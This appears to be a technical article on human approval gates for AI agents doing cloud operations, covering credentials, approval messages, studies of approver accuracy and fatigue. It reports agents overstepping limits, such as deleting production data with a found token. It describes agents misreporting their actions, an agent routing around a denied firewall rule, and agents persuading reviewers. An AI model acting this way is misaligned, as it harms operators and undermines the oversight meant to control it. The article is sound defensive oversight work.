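In both accounts, access was broader than intended, and both support attaching the approval check to the permission itself. They differ on how much the agent added to the risk. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but may have been much less likely to consider deletion a sensible repair.

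How much the new peer review helps depends on what the second person approves. If a colleague approves access for the afternoon, an agent using that access could still delete an environment without further approval. This is a standing grant, an approval given once that covers later operations. If the colleague must approve each change, the deletion itself needs approval. Amazon doesn't specify in its statement which kind of review it means.

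A gate on an agent's operations also misses changes that people make on an agent's advice. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) linked crashes of Amazon's retail website in March to inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an old wiki. If engineers then made the change themselves, the agent sent no command for a gate to hold. Amazon disputes AI's role here too, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its cause was unrelated to AI, according to Fortune (2026). However, internal documents had first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and someone removed the reference before the meeting about the outages. Peer review of every production change would cover these cases regardless of who is right.

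### Giving the agent its own identity

The agent at PocketOS used a token meant for another job, and the one at AWS reportedly had its operator's permissions. Giving an agent its own identity lets an administrator limit what the agent can do without limiting the engineer who operates it.

Podala Narasimha gives each agent its own identity with read-only permissions by default. He also excludes some kinds of reading, such as reading stored secrets. The passwords and keys stored there may allow an agent to do far more than read. For the port 5432 repair, the agent needs the application's log and the security group's rules, but not the file that holds the database password.

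ServiceNow recommends that an agent's permissions should not exceed those of the person deploying it. The reports about Kiro suggest that this is too generous, since matching the operator's permissions was the problem. Podala Narasimha proposes a credential that names both the user and the agent, so that a tool can allow only what both of them may do:

$$P_{\text{call}} = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{agent}}$$

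Here *P* stands for a set of permitted operations. A junior engineer can't gain the agent's permissions by using it, and an administrator's request doesn't give the agent administrator permissions. If the agent's set contains only read operations, no user can get it to open a port directly.

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a technical review, Jarmak (2026) describes her own data service, which offers no way to change data, makes each request under the identity of the person who asked, and records that person in its log. She notes that requests can fail under this arrangement when the user lacks a permission that a shared account used to supply. A company should then decide whether the task needs that permission, rather than return to the shared account.

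### Releasing a credential after approval

If the agent can only read, another program has to make the approved change. In the port 5432 example, this could be a small program called an executor, which works as follows:

1. The agent proposes the narrow rule, using an identity that can't edit security groups.
2. An authorised approver presses Approve, and the approval service checks the click.
3. The executor asks AWS for a temporary credential that covers only adding inbound rules to `sg-database`.
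4. The executor runs the saved command and discards the credential.
5. The agent receives the result and tests the connection.

Until someone approves, the agent has no access to a credential that could open the port. Even after approval, it receives only the result. AWS DevOps Agent similarly carries out approved actions with temporary, restricted credentials, but its own session holds them.

A short lifetime limits the damage from a lost credential. The PocketOS token was long-lived, so it still worked when the agent found it. A 15-minute credential would be useless the next day. But 15 minutes is a hundred times as long as the nine seconds in Crane's account, so the credential also needs a narrow scope, and the executor should keep it away from the agent.

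The separate identity achieves little if old keys remain on the agent's machine. Before relying on the gate, the company has to find those keys, revoke the ones it no longer needs, and move the rest to a secrets manager, a service that releases credentials only to authorised programs. The agent's permissions must also exclude the executor and the database of approvals, because an agent that could edit either one could in effect approve its own requests.

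### Confirmation in the provider's API

The provider can also build a safeguard into the operation itself, so that it applies however the operation is called, including with a token forgotten in a file. Before the PocketOS incident, a Railway volume deleted through the dashboard remained recoverable for 48 hours, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. People mostly used the dashboard, while agents tended to use the API.

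Crane asked for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggested typing the volume's name or answering a text message or email. Typing the name makes a distracted person stop and look, but it does much less to stop an agent, which can fill in a name as easily as any other part of a command. A message to a person works better, as long as the agent has no access to that person's phone or inbox.

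Railway instead chose to delay deletion. Abdelwahab writes that every deletion through the API can now be reversed for 48 hours and that Railway also delays deleting the backups. The company is also reconsidering how it presents the choice of tokens. A delay suits automated scripts, which have long relied on Railway to accept authenticated calls without confirmation. Scripts can't answer a confirmation message, but they can keep running while the deleted data is still recoverable.

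The delay helps only if someone notices the mistake within two days, and the application may be offline in the meantime. A delay would also be a poor safeguard for port 5432, because waiting 48 hours to add the rule would keep the shop closed, and removing the rule later wouldn't undo a leak. The API would need a person's confirmation before that rule takes effect.

Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own connection for agents, which uses short-lived tokens, keeps none on disk and offers a fixed set of tools. A safe set of tools doesn't stop an agent from using a powerful token it finds elsewhere, as happened at PocketOS, so his claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

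### Emergency access

An approval gate that the agent can't bypass can also lock out the people who need to make a repair. If Slack is down or the approval service has crashed, nobody can approve the rule that would bring the shop back. A developer might then be tempted to let commands through whenever the service fails to respond. Jarmak calls this a fail-open gate. In one of her own projects, a check was meant to block code changes until someone had reproduced the fault, but it stopped blocking anything when a program it needed was missing.

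Emergency access gives people another way to act during a failure, so the approval gate can stay closed. Jarmak argues that a gate with no exceptions can become unsafe when waiting does more harm than acting, and that a gate whose exceptions leave no lasting record becomes optional under pressure. She recommends recording who was responsible for each exception, the reason, the scope, the evidence available at the time and the follow-up.

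For the shop, an administrator could create an emergency role that only on-call engineers can take on, after a fresh login and for at most an hour. The engineer adds the narrow rule by hand. Using the role alerts the rest of the team, and a colleague reviews the change the next morning. The agent's identity should never be able to take on this role. If engineers need the role every week, the ordinary gate is probably too slow or covers too much.

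### Testing whether a refusal works

Jarmak uses four conditions from Sterz and colleagues' 2024 framework on human oversight to judge whether a human gate is effective. The table applies them to the port 5432 request.

| Condition | What it requires | A test for the port rule |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The approver can stop or change the operation | After the approver presses Deny, the security group has no new rule |
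| Epistemic access | The approver can get the relevant evidence before deciding | The approver can open the group's current rules and the list of machines that use it |
| Self-control | The approver can make a real choice, without a forced default or an impossible workload | A request that nobody answers expires without running |
| Fitting intentions | The approver expects to check for the risk in question and is prepared to do so | When asked what they are looking for, the approver mentions exposure to the internet |

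The evidence for these conditions is limited. Jarmak says that nobody has validated the framework as a universal test. She also cites Green (2022), who compared 41 government policies with research on how people use computers and concluded that people generally could not perform the oversight the policies assigned to them. The conditions are useful for finding faults, but meeting all four doesn't prove that an approver will catch a bad command.

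Jarmak's approval queue failed this audit, even though she had designed it to reserve certain decisions for people. Some components were missing, so scripts could run without waiting for a person. The queue also built commands without validating them, so the command that ran might not match the proposal the reviewer had read. Comparing hashes, as described earlier, addresses the mismatch but not the missing components. This is one engineer's report about her own system, and she doesn't claim it shows how often gates fail, but it does show that a queue can collect decisions without controlling what runs.

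One recommendation is to test an approval gate by making its parts fail in an isolated environment, where a failed test can't damage production. For a request to open a port, a tester would submit the request, press Deny and then check the security group itself, because the approval record could show "denied" while the port is open. The tester would repeat this with an expired approval, an edited command and each supporting service switched off in turn. A request that bypasses the gate using the agent's own credential should fail too. The tests should use the accounts the agent and the approver normally use, since an administrator's account may succeed where theirs would not.

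The results also affect who should be held responsible for a mistake. If the on-call engineer's refusal doesn't stop the command, holding that engineer responsible for the open port doesn't make anyone safer. Jarmak's two options for the company are to give the engineer the authority, information, tools and time to stop the operation, or to make the person who already has them responsible.

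## What does an approver need to see to judge a network change?

An approval gate can hold every command and still let a bad one through, if the approver can't tell that it is bad. In the port 5432 example, the on-call engineer receives the request on a phone at 03:02. The simplest message contains only the command:

```
The agent wants to run:

aws ec2 authorize-security-group-ingress
    --group-id sg-database
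    --protocol tcp --port 5432
    --cidr 0.0.0.0/0

[Deny]  [Approve]
```

Nothing in this message is false, and an engineer who works with AWS every day may notice 0.0.0.0/0 and press Deny. But it doesn't show whether `sg-database` protects the shop's orders or a test copy, whether the internet can reach that database, or what the agent is trying to fix. The approver would have to log in to AWS to find out, and someone who has just woken up may guess instead. A better message includes the answers:

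```
OPEN PORT 5432 ON orders-db TO THE WHOLE INTERNET?
Request 4817, production account

TASK, as the engineer typed it
  "The shop can't reach its database. Please fix it."

EXACT CHANGE
  Add to sg-database: allow TCP port 5432 from 0.0.0.0/0

COMPUTED AT 03:01: who can reach port 5432
                now              after the change
  orders-db     backup server    any IPv4 address
  reports-db    backup server    any machine in the private network

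NARROWER RULE
  Allow TCP port 5432 from sg-application
  Computed: adds only the shop's 6 servers, for both databases

TO UNDO
  Delete the rule. This won't recover data that someone has copied.

WRITTEN BY THE AGENT, NOT CHECKED
  "No current rule admits the application, so connections time out."

EXPIRES AT 03:12 without running

[Deny]  [Use narrower rule]  [Approve as written]  [See full change]
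```

In this version, the security group also protects a second database, which the agent hadn't mentioned. Only `orders-db` has a public address, so the same rule exposes the two databases to different groups of machines.

### What people look at first

Approvers may read only part of either message. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use AI agents, mainly for coding. When a permission request arrives, 31.8% check the file it names and 25.2% focus on the command or title. An approver with the same habits would look at `sg-database` and `authorize-security-group-ingress`, which are the same in the narrow and wide rules. The second message therefore uses the consequence as its title. A program should fill in that title from a fixed template, because an agent that considers the rule routine might write "Restore database connection"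 instead.

About two thirds of the practitioners (67.3%) were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. An approver who didn't set the task can't judge whether a request fits it unless the message states the task. The message should quote the engineer, since an agent could paraphrase "please fix it" as "open the database".

Salerno and colleagues also recommend showing whether and how people can undo an action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a coloured signal, ranging from green for easily reversed actions to red for irreversible ones. A single colour would mislead the approver here, because the rule is easy to delete but a leak is permanent.

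*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much extra information helps. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests from an agent, using one of four approval screens. Half the requests would have broken the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
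| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The description and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's instructions and a log of the agent's steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, joined into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the benefit of arranging them around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, the last screen lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The volunteers came from social media and judged emails, documents and purchases, so on-call engineers may do better or worse. Still, the results support using the longer message, and 17 extra seconds is a small delay during an outage.

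The experiment mostly concerned actions that look harmless until someone connects them with earlier steps. In one example, the user tells the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", and the agent asks to send a file built from raw invoice rows. Firewall changes can combine in the same way. If a database has no public address, a rule that opens port 5432 to 0.0.0.0/0 doesn't expose it to the internet. The next day, the agent might ask to give the database a public address without mentioning that port. An approver would notice the danger only if the message showed who could reach the database after both changes.

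### Computed facts and the agent's claims

The second message separates facts computed by a program from the sentence written by the agent. The service takes the exact change from the saved command. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to web-browsing agents by building the approval text from the pending action instead of from the model's description of it.

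A program can also compute who will be able to connect, by reading the firewall rules, addresses and routes. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) says network engineers already have mature ways to check whether a change would break reachability or conflict with policy. A developer should check what a tool's "dry run" computes before relying on it. For example, the `--dry-run` option for this AWS command tests only whether the caller has permission, not who could connect afterwards.

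Approvers have reason to want a source of information independent of the agent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of practitioners doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed. One person they interviewed had approved an action, and the agent then did something different from what the person expected. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a participant checking an agent's food order believed the agent's claim in its log that it had added three items to the cart, when it had added only two. For the port rule, the approval service should read the cloud account with its own read-only access, so that it doesn't present the agent's mistakes as facts.

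A program can be wrong as well. Hossain and colleagues built one that traces where an agent's files came from, and tested it on 120 cases that broke the user's instructions. It flagged 107 of them, missed seven and returned "unknown" for the other six. The approval message should also show "unknown" when, for example, the program can't read the routes of a connected network. If the message left that line out, the approver might assume that nobody there could connect.

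Some claims are hard for a program to settle, such as whether the missing rule caused the outage, so the message can link to the log lines the agent relied on. An engineer who remembers that a colleague moved the application last week may find the explanation convincing, unless the logs show time-outs from before the move.

### Should the approver read the agent's reasoning?

AWS and Anthropic give different advice about the agent's reasoning, though for different reviewers. AWS tells companies to show human reviewers the agent's reasoning chain, the proposed action, the data sources and the possible consequences. It warns that review becomes a formality if reviewers see only the proposed action.

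In its coding agent's auto mode, Anthropic withholds the agent's reasoning from the model that reviews its actions. The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the agent's descriptions of those calls. Anthropic is concerned that the agent could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision with a claim such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier".

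Anthropic tested this choice and found that the model reviewer did worse on a set of real overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and tool results. The test added both at once, so it doesn't show how much of the decline came from persuasion. Anthropic thinks the shorter record was also easier to read. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for, which is another reason to include the engineer's task in the approval message.

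People can be persuaded too. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three 12-person studies of how people check the work of an agent that uses a web browser. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed "reasonable". In the second study, participants found the fewest errors when they saw a flowchart of that process. In the third, they found errors faster with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. But their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. These small studies tested finished answers, so they are only suggestive evidence of how an engineer would judge a firewall rule.

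But an approver, unlike the model reviewer in auto mode, can check the agent's claims. If the agent writes that `sg-database` protects only a test database, the approver can look up the group or ask a colleague. Seeing the reasoning therefore helps the approver catch a mistaken assumption that the command alone would not reveal. Anthropic notes that reading a model's reasoning could also expose a bad intention behind an action that looks harmless.

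Approvers may also not read long reasoning. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skipped reviewing it because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. AWS accepts that the full record is too large for a notification and recommends highlighting the key factors in the decision.

Anthropic's argument therefore applies partly to human approvers. It supports keeping the agent's case for the change out of the title and below the computed facts, so that the approver sees who could connect before reading why the agent thinks the change is fine. It doesn't justify hiding all the reasoning. The message can include one sentence of diagnosis and link to the rest. If the agent lists its assumptions separately, a program can check some of them, such as which databases the group protects. Neither company reports testing this arrangement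 with human approvers.

### Offering more than yes or no

When the agent's diagnosis is right but its rule is too wide, approving the request in the first message exposes the database, and denying it leaves the shop offline until the agent tries again. The second message also offers the narrower rule.

In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) studied a similar idea with 16 people. Their program, ConLeash, sits between an agent and its tools and offers permissions with limits, such as access to one folder or email to one recipient. Each participant worked through six recorded tasks, three with ConLeash and three with the usual Allow, Deny and Always Allow buttons. The researchers varied the order and which tasks used ConLeash. In four of the tasks, the agent went beyond the request. For example, after fixing a bug in a login program, it read a secret key.

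Participants chose an "Always Allow" option in 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash, where each of these grants had a limit, and in 13.3% with the usual buttons, where the grants were unlimited. Their median confidence that later operations would stay within what they intended was 5 on a five-point scale with ConLeash and 3 without it. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

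The study shows that people will use limited options when they have them. But Li and colleagues don't report how many of the agent's oversteps participants approved with each set of buttons, so the study doesn't show that the options stop more mistakes. The researchers also built ConLeash, and one of them moderated every session, which may have raised the ratings. The limited options were standing grants for repeated work, whereas the narrower choice for port 5432 should add a single rule one time.

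*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests a Modify button that opens the action's details for editing. Editing is more flexible than picking a prepared rule, but riskier on a phone. An approver who typed /1 instead of /16 at the end of an address range would admit half of all IPv4 addresses. Either way, the service should treat the result as a new command, with its own hash and newly computed facts.

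An approver can also set the scope of a refusal. After the approver denies 0.0.0.0/0, the agent could propose 0.0.0.0/1 and 128.0.0.0/1, which together cover the same addresses. Salerno and colleagues therefore want tools to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. In three further tasks, participants in the ConLeash study wrote prohibitions in their own words, and the program correctly enforced 45 of 48. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague. For the port request, the approver could choose "Deny any source outside the private network", which would also rule out 0.0.0.0/1 and 128.0.0.0/1.

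### When the change doesn't fit in a message

The second message fits on a phone, with some scrolling, because it concerns one rule and two databases. A lock screen may show only its first line or two. A change to 40 rules across several networks wouldn't fit, and a summary could leave out the one rule that matters.

For larger changes, the message should link to a page that shows the old and new rules side by side, the route from the internet to each database, the relevant log lines and the agent's reasoning. Bilal and colleagues treat drafting a change and applying it as separate permissions, so the agent can prepare the full list of changes for this page without being able to apply them. AWS recommends showing these details on the same login-protected page where the approver gives the decision. For approvers without access to that page, it suggests a link that expires quickly. Anyone who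 obtains the link can open it until it expires, so the company should first remove any passwords from the logs.

The approver should also go to the full view when the program returns "unknown" for who could connect, or when the danger depends on a chain of earlier steps. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, participants judging requests that depended on earlier steps approved 7 of 30 unsafe ones with the log and 7 of 30 with the consequence statement. The researchers suggest such cases may need a diagram or a step-by-step explanation.

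In these cases, the service can offer Approve only on the full page, not in the chat message. Deny can stay in the chat, because an approver who isn't sure can safely keep the port closed until they can get to a laptop.

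## How often do human approvers stop a wrong action?

Nobody appears to have measured how often engineers refuse an agent's bad cloud commands. In the closest experiment, people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant and refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond its task. An approver who did equally well on the port 5432 request would approve the wide rule about 40% of the time. Studies of programmers and software releases can help readers judge how far the experiment's results apply to cloud work.

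### An experiment with three ways of giving permission

Yan (2026) ran the experiment for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* in August 2026 and registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data. The 113 participants were US residents who did not work in software. Each spent about 11 minutes supervising an assistant through one scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages to fill in details.

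Every participant saw the same plain description of each action, but they used one of three designs:

- **Per-action approval.** 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Model review.** 44 people decided only the actions that a model reviewer passed on to them. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 judge each action once beforehand, so everyone in this group received the same ten requests.
- **User rules.** 35 people began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. The software then applied their choices.

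| | Per-action approval | Model review | User rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Under per-action approval, 94.1% of the necessary actions still ran, and the rate was also high in the other two groups, so people did not get these results by refusing everything.

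User rules did worst, blocking 97 of 245 overreach actions. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of per-action approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between user rules and model review was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan also added people to the user-rules group after random assignment had finished, but the gap from per-action approval was similar in the original random sample, at 25.0 points.

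The 53.9% for model review is the share of overreach that the participants stopped. The model passed all seven overreach actions on to a person, along with three necessary ones, and the participants approved the other 46.1% of the overreach.

### Why the users' own rules blocked so little

Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until an action came up. Only the other 26 rules settled it in advance, 16 with "never" and 10 with "allow". As a result, participants received 199 of the 245 overreach actions as requests, and they approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran, and an approval log would list all 133 as properly authorised.

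For each overreach action, the table shows the share of requests that participants approved. The last column covers only participants whose rule for that kind of action was "ask".

| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Model review | User rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
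| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who had set rules approved each of these actions more often than people who had not. This may be partly because the strictest participants chose "never" and so dropped out of the last column. That can't explain the weaker blocking overall, because the 39.6% includes the automatic refusals. Participants may have assumed that requests that got past their rules were fairly safe, but the experiment didn't test this.

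Before the simulated day began, Yan also asked participants about similar actions. Participants later approved 24 of the 56 requests for actions that they themselves had said the assistant should never take.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks didn't require it, and many people would be happy for an assistant to confirm their flight. Excluding the airport call, participants under per-action approval blocked 67.6% of the overreach. But about a third of them let the assistant permanently delete a work record that nobody had asked it to touch. Of the actions on the list, that deletion is the most like a cloud operation.

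### How far this applies to cloud work

Yan's participants judged travel insurance, not firewall rules. They had no technical training, but they didn't need any to understand what it means to read private messages. An on-call engineer knows far more about networks but faces a harder question. The participants also had nothing real to lose, and they spent about eight seconds on each decision under per-action approval. An engineer responsible for a production database would probably take longer.

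The 60% also looks optimistic because seven of the 18 actions, more than a third, were overreach. Approvers are likely to be less attentive in a company where nearly every request is harmless.

The poor result for user rules is weak evidence about rules that a company enforces. Yan's participants each wrote four broad rules for themselves and could choose "ask" to leave any decision for later. A security team can forbid 0.0.0.0/0 on database ports for everyone, and the engineer who answers the request has no "ask" option.

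One finding that probably does carry over is that participants reported feeling in control in all three designs, including the one that blocked the fewest bad commands. A company that asks its engineers whether they feel in control of an agent will learn little about how many bad commands they stop.

### Do technical people do better?

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues, described earlier, also used volunteers, who stopped between 45% and 76% of unsafe requests depending on what the screen showed. The closest evidence about people with technical skills comes from a study about code.

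In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who knew Python six small programming tasks and an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. The wide firewall rule is a similar mistake, because it brings the shop back online and passes a connection test.

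Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate rose with self-rated skill, from 16.7% for beginners to 39.1% for intermediate programmers and 57.1% for advanced ones, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds for cloud work, a company should choose approvers for their knowledge of the system rather than their experience with agents.

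Participants' confidence was again a poor indicator of whether they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks with a missed defect, the participant rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, though they must have spent some of the extra time on the repair.

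Participants resolved 27.8% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. Practice may account for some of the gain, but telling approvers about the bad commands they let through takes little effort and is worth trying.

These results don't directly show how often approvers stop wrong actions, because reviewing a program is harder than reading one firewall rule, and an approver only has to refuse a bad command, not repair it. But the study gives reason to doubt that engineering expertise alone is enough to catch nearly everything.

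### Evidence from software releases

Companies required approval for software changes long before AI agents began writing software. Many still require a change approval board or a senior manager from outside the team to approve a change before it goes live. DORA, a software delivery research programme that is now part of Google, has studied whether this helps.

According to DORA's *streamlining change approval*, which summarises its 2019 report, approval by people outside the team was associated with slower delivery. DORA found no evidence that a more formal external review was associated with a lower change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure in production. It attributes this to slow approval, which leads teams to release larger batches of changes less often, and larger batches carry more risk. It also notes that people far removed from a change may not understand its effects.

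In *Accelerate* (2018), an earlier book from the same research, Forsgren, Humble and Kim go further and call external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*). In their data, external approval was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, but not with the change fail rate.

That conclusion is stronger than a correlation can support. The research compares companies that chose their own approval process, and DORA itself notes that organisations often add approvals after stability problems. If companies with fragile systems set up approval boards more often, a board could prevent some failures and still leave its company with as many as a company without one.

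A change fail rate also counts a brief slowdown and a deleted database as one failure each, so an approval gate that stopped one disastrous command a year would hardly alter the rate, even if it saved the company. The findings concern changes that people wrote and tested over days, with review by a board that might meet every two weeks, while an agent's request during an outage goes to one engineer with perhaps ten minutes to answer.

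DORA recommends review by a colleague who knows the work, automated tests, and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. It lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake, because people then can't give enough attention to the risky ones. *The New Change Management*, a report by the analyst firm Forrester, also found that sending every change to a board had no correlation with better availability, while effective change management as a whole correlated strongly with it. For an agent's operations, this favours asking an engineer who runs the system to approve only those that could do serious harm.

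### What a person can judge that a rule cannot

A fixed rule can check only facts that someone has recorded in a form a program can read, but people often know things that nobody has recorded.

Some of these facts concern what the user meant. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to remove the old orders database. The shop has one that it replaced last month and another that it will replace next week. The agent picks the second. Its role permits the deletion, a recent backup exists, and the command is well formed, so the command passes every rule. The engineer who made the request would see at once that it is the wrong database. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user intended.

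Other facts concern what is happening around the system. An agent looking for ways to cut costs might find a storage volume that no application is using and propose deleting it. A colleague might know that a migration program will copy the last data from that volume tonight. A rule could check for a "migration in progress" label, but only if someone had added one.

Whether an action is right also depends on the circumstances. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues list users' "subjective and changing correctness criteria" among the challenges of checking an agent's work. An engineer might approve restarting the payment service at 03:00 during an outage but refuse the same restart on the busiest shopping day of the year.

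Approvers can add this kind of judgement only if they have the relevant knowledge. The requester knows which database they meant, and the colleague running the migration knows about the volume. The on-call engineer who receives the message may know neither, and can then do little more than a rule would. Before a deletion, the service could ask the requester to confirm the target and the system's owner to confirm that nobody still needs it. After a refusal, the company can often record the missing fact, for example by labelling the volume, so that a program catches the next such request.

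Hossain and colleagues reach a related conclusion from further tests of their file-tracing program. With a full record of the agent's steps and no human help, the program cut the number of test runs in which one agent did something forbidden from 52 to 6 out of 120. When the researchers removed part of that record, the program returned "unknown" more often. Blocking every such case reduced the share of legitimate tasks that finished from 83.3% to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing, but they didn't test how well people decide them. An approver who has no more information than the program may just guess.

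### The missing field evidence

Bilal and colleagues searched the research on AI agents in network and cloud operations up to 28 August 2026. They found no study whose main contribution was to evaluate how people work with an operational agent over time. Some studies asked engineers whether an agent's diagnosis was correct or readable. None of this work measured reviewer fatigue, excessive trust in the agent or loss of skill over sustained use.

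*How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (2026) describes 105 engineers who built and ran a large demonstration network for a public exhibition. They had a chatbot that could run commands on the network's real devices, and 68.1% of their ratings of it were positive. These ratings measure helpfulness, not how often the engineers stopped a wrong action. An engineer might well give a high rating to an answer that brought a shop back online by opening port 5432 to everyone.

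A company can collect some of this evidence itself. Bilal and colleagues recommend logging acceptances, modifications, refusals, overrides and emergency bypasses separately. The company can use such a log to calculate how often approvers refuse requests, but not how many bad commands they approve. To estimate how often approvers catch bad commands, it could add deliberately wrong requests to the queue and make sure that the service never runs them, even if they are approved. If approvers refused 30 out of 50, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 74%. The planted requests should resemble real mistakes, since absurd ones would inflate the estimate.

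### When review is worth its cost

Even an approver who misses many bad commands can be worth asking. Whether it pays depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the share of requests that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of wrong requests that the approver stops.
- *L* is the average loss when a wrong request runs.
- *c* is the cost of one review.

Without review, the expected loss per request is *pL*. With review, the company pays *c* every time and still suffers the wrong requests that the approver misses, so the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Review is cheaper when

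$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose that a wrong operation costs $50,000 on average, a review costs $10 of an engineer's time, and the approver stops 60% of wrong requests, which is close to Yan's result for per-action approval. The dollar figures are invented. With these numbers, *dL* is $30,000, and review saves money if more than 1 request in 3,000 is wrong. If the approver stopped only 20%, review would still save money if more than 1 request in 1,000 were wrong.

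The size of the loss usually matters more, because it varies far more between operations. Throughout the table, *c* is $10 and *d* is 0.6.

| Average loss from a wrong operation | Review pays if more than this share is wrong |
|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 3 |
| $500 | 1 in 30 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 1 in 60,000 |

By this measure, it is worth asking a person before the agent deletes a production database, even if the agent is almost always right, but not before every log read.

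The simple condition leaves out the harm when an approver refuses or delays a good request. In Yan's experiment, about 6% of necessary actions didn't run under per-action approval. If approvers refused 6% of good requests and each refusal cost $500 in extra downtime, the average review would cost about $30 more. The threshold in the $50,000 example would then rise from 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 750. During an outage, the delay can easily cost more than the engineer's time.

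It takes a long run of correct requests to show that review is unnecessary. If none of an agent's last *n* requests was wrong, the true share of wrong requests could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To be confident that fewer than 1 in 3,000 are wrong, a company would need about 9,000 requests in a row without a mistake. At 20 requests a week, that would take more than eight years, and the company would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

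A company should estimate *p* and *d* from the requests that reach the approver. If a fixed rule already blocks the obvious mistakes, fewer of the remaining requests are wrong, and the wrong ones are probably harder to spot. The formula also uses a fixed *d*, although each extra request may leave the approver less attention for the next.

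## How does approval fatigue weaken the gate?

An engineer who would refuse the wide rule for port 5432 on Monday might approve it on Friday, after twenty similar but harmless requests. Two processes can cause this. Habituation, a weaker response to something a person has seen many times, leads the approver to read the message less closely. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals without checking them enough, leads the approver to stop looking for mistakes because the agent is usually right. Changing how the message looks each time may counter habituation, but it won't correct an approver who believes that the agent never makes mistakes.

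### Repeated warnings on phones and computers

In 2011, Android phones asked for approval much as an agent does. After a user pressed Download, the phone listed the permissions the app requested, and the user could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 install apps on their own phones in a laboratory. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Of the laboratory participants, 42% didn't know the permissions existed, though they had presumably tapped through the list many times. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allow.

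These figures show low attention at one moment, and some participants may never have read the list. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to show that attention declines.

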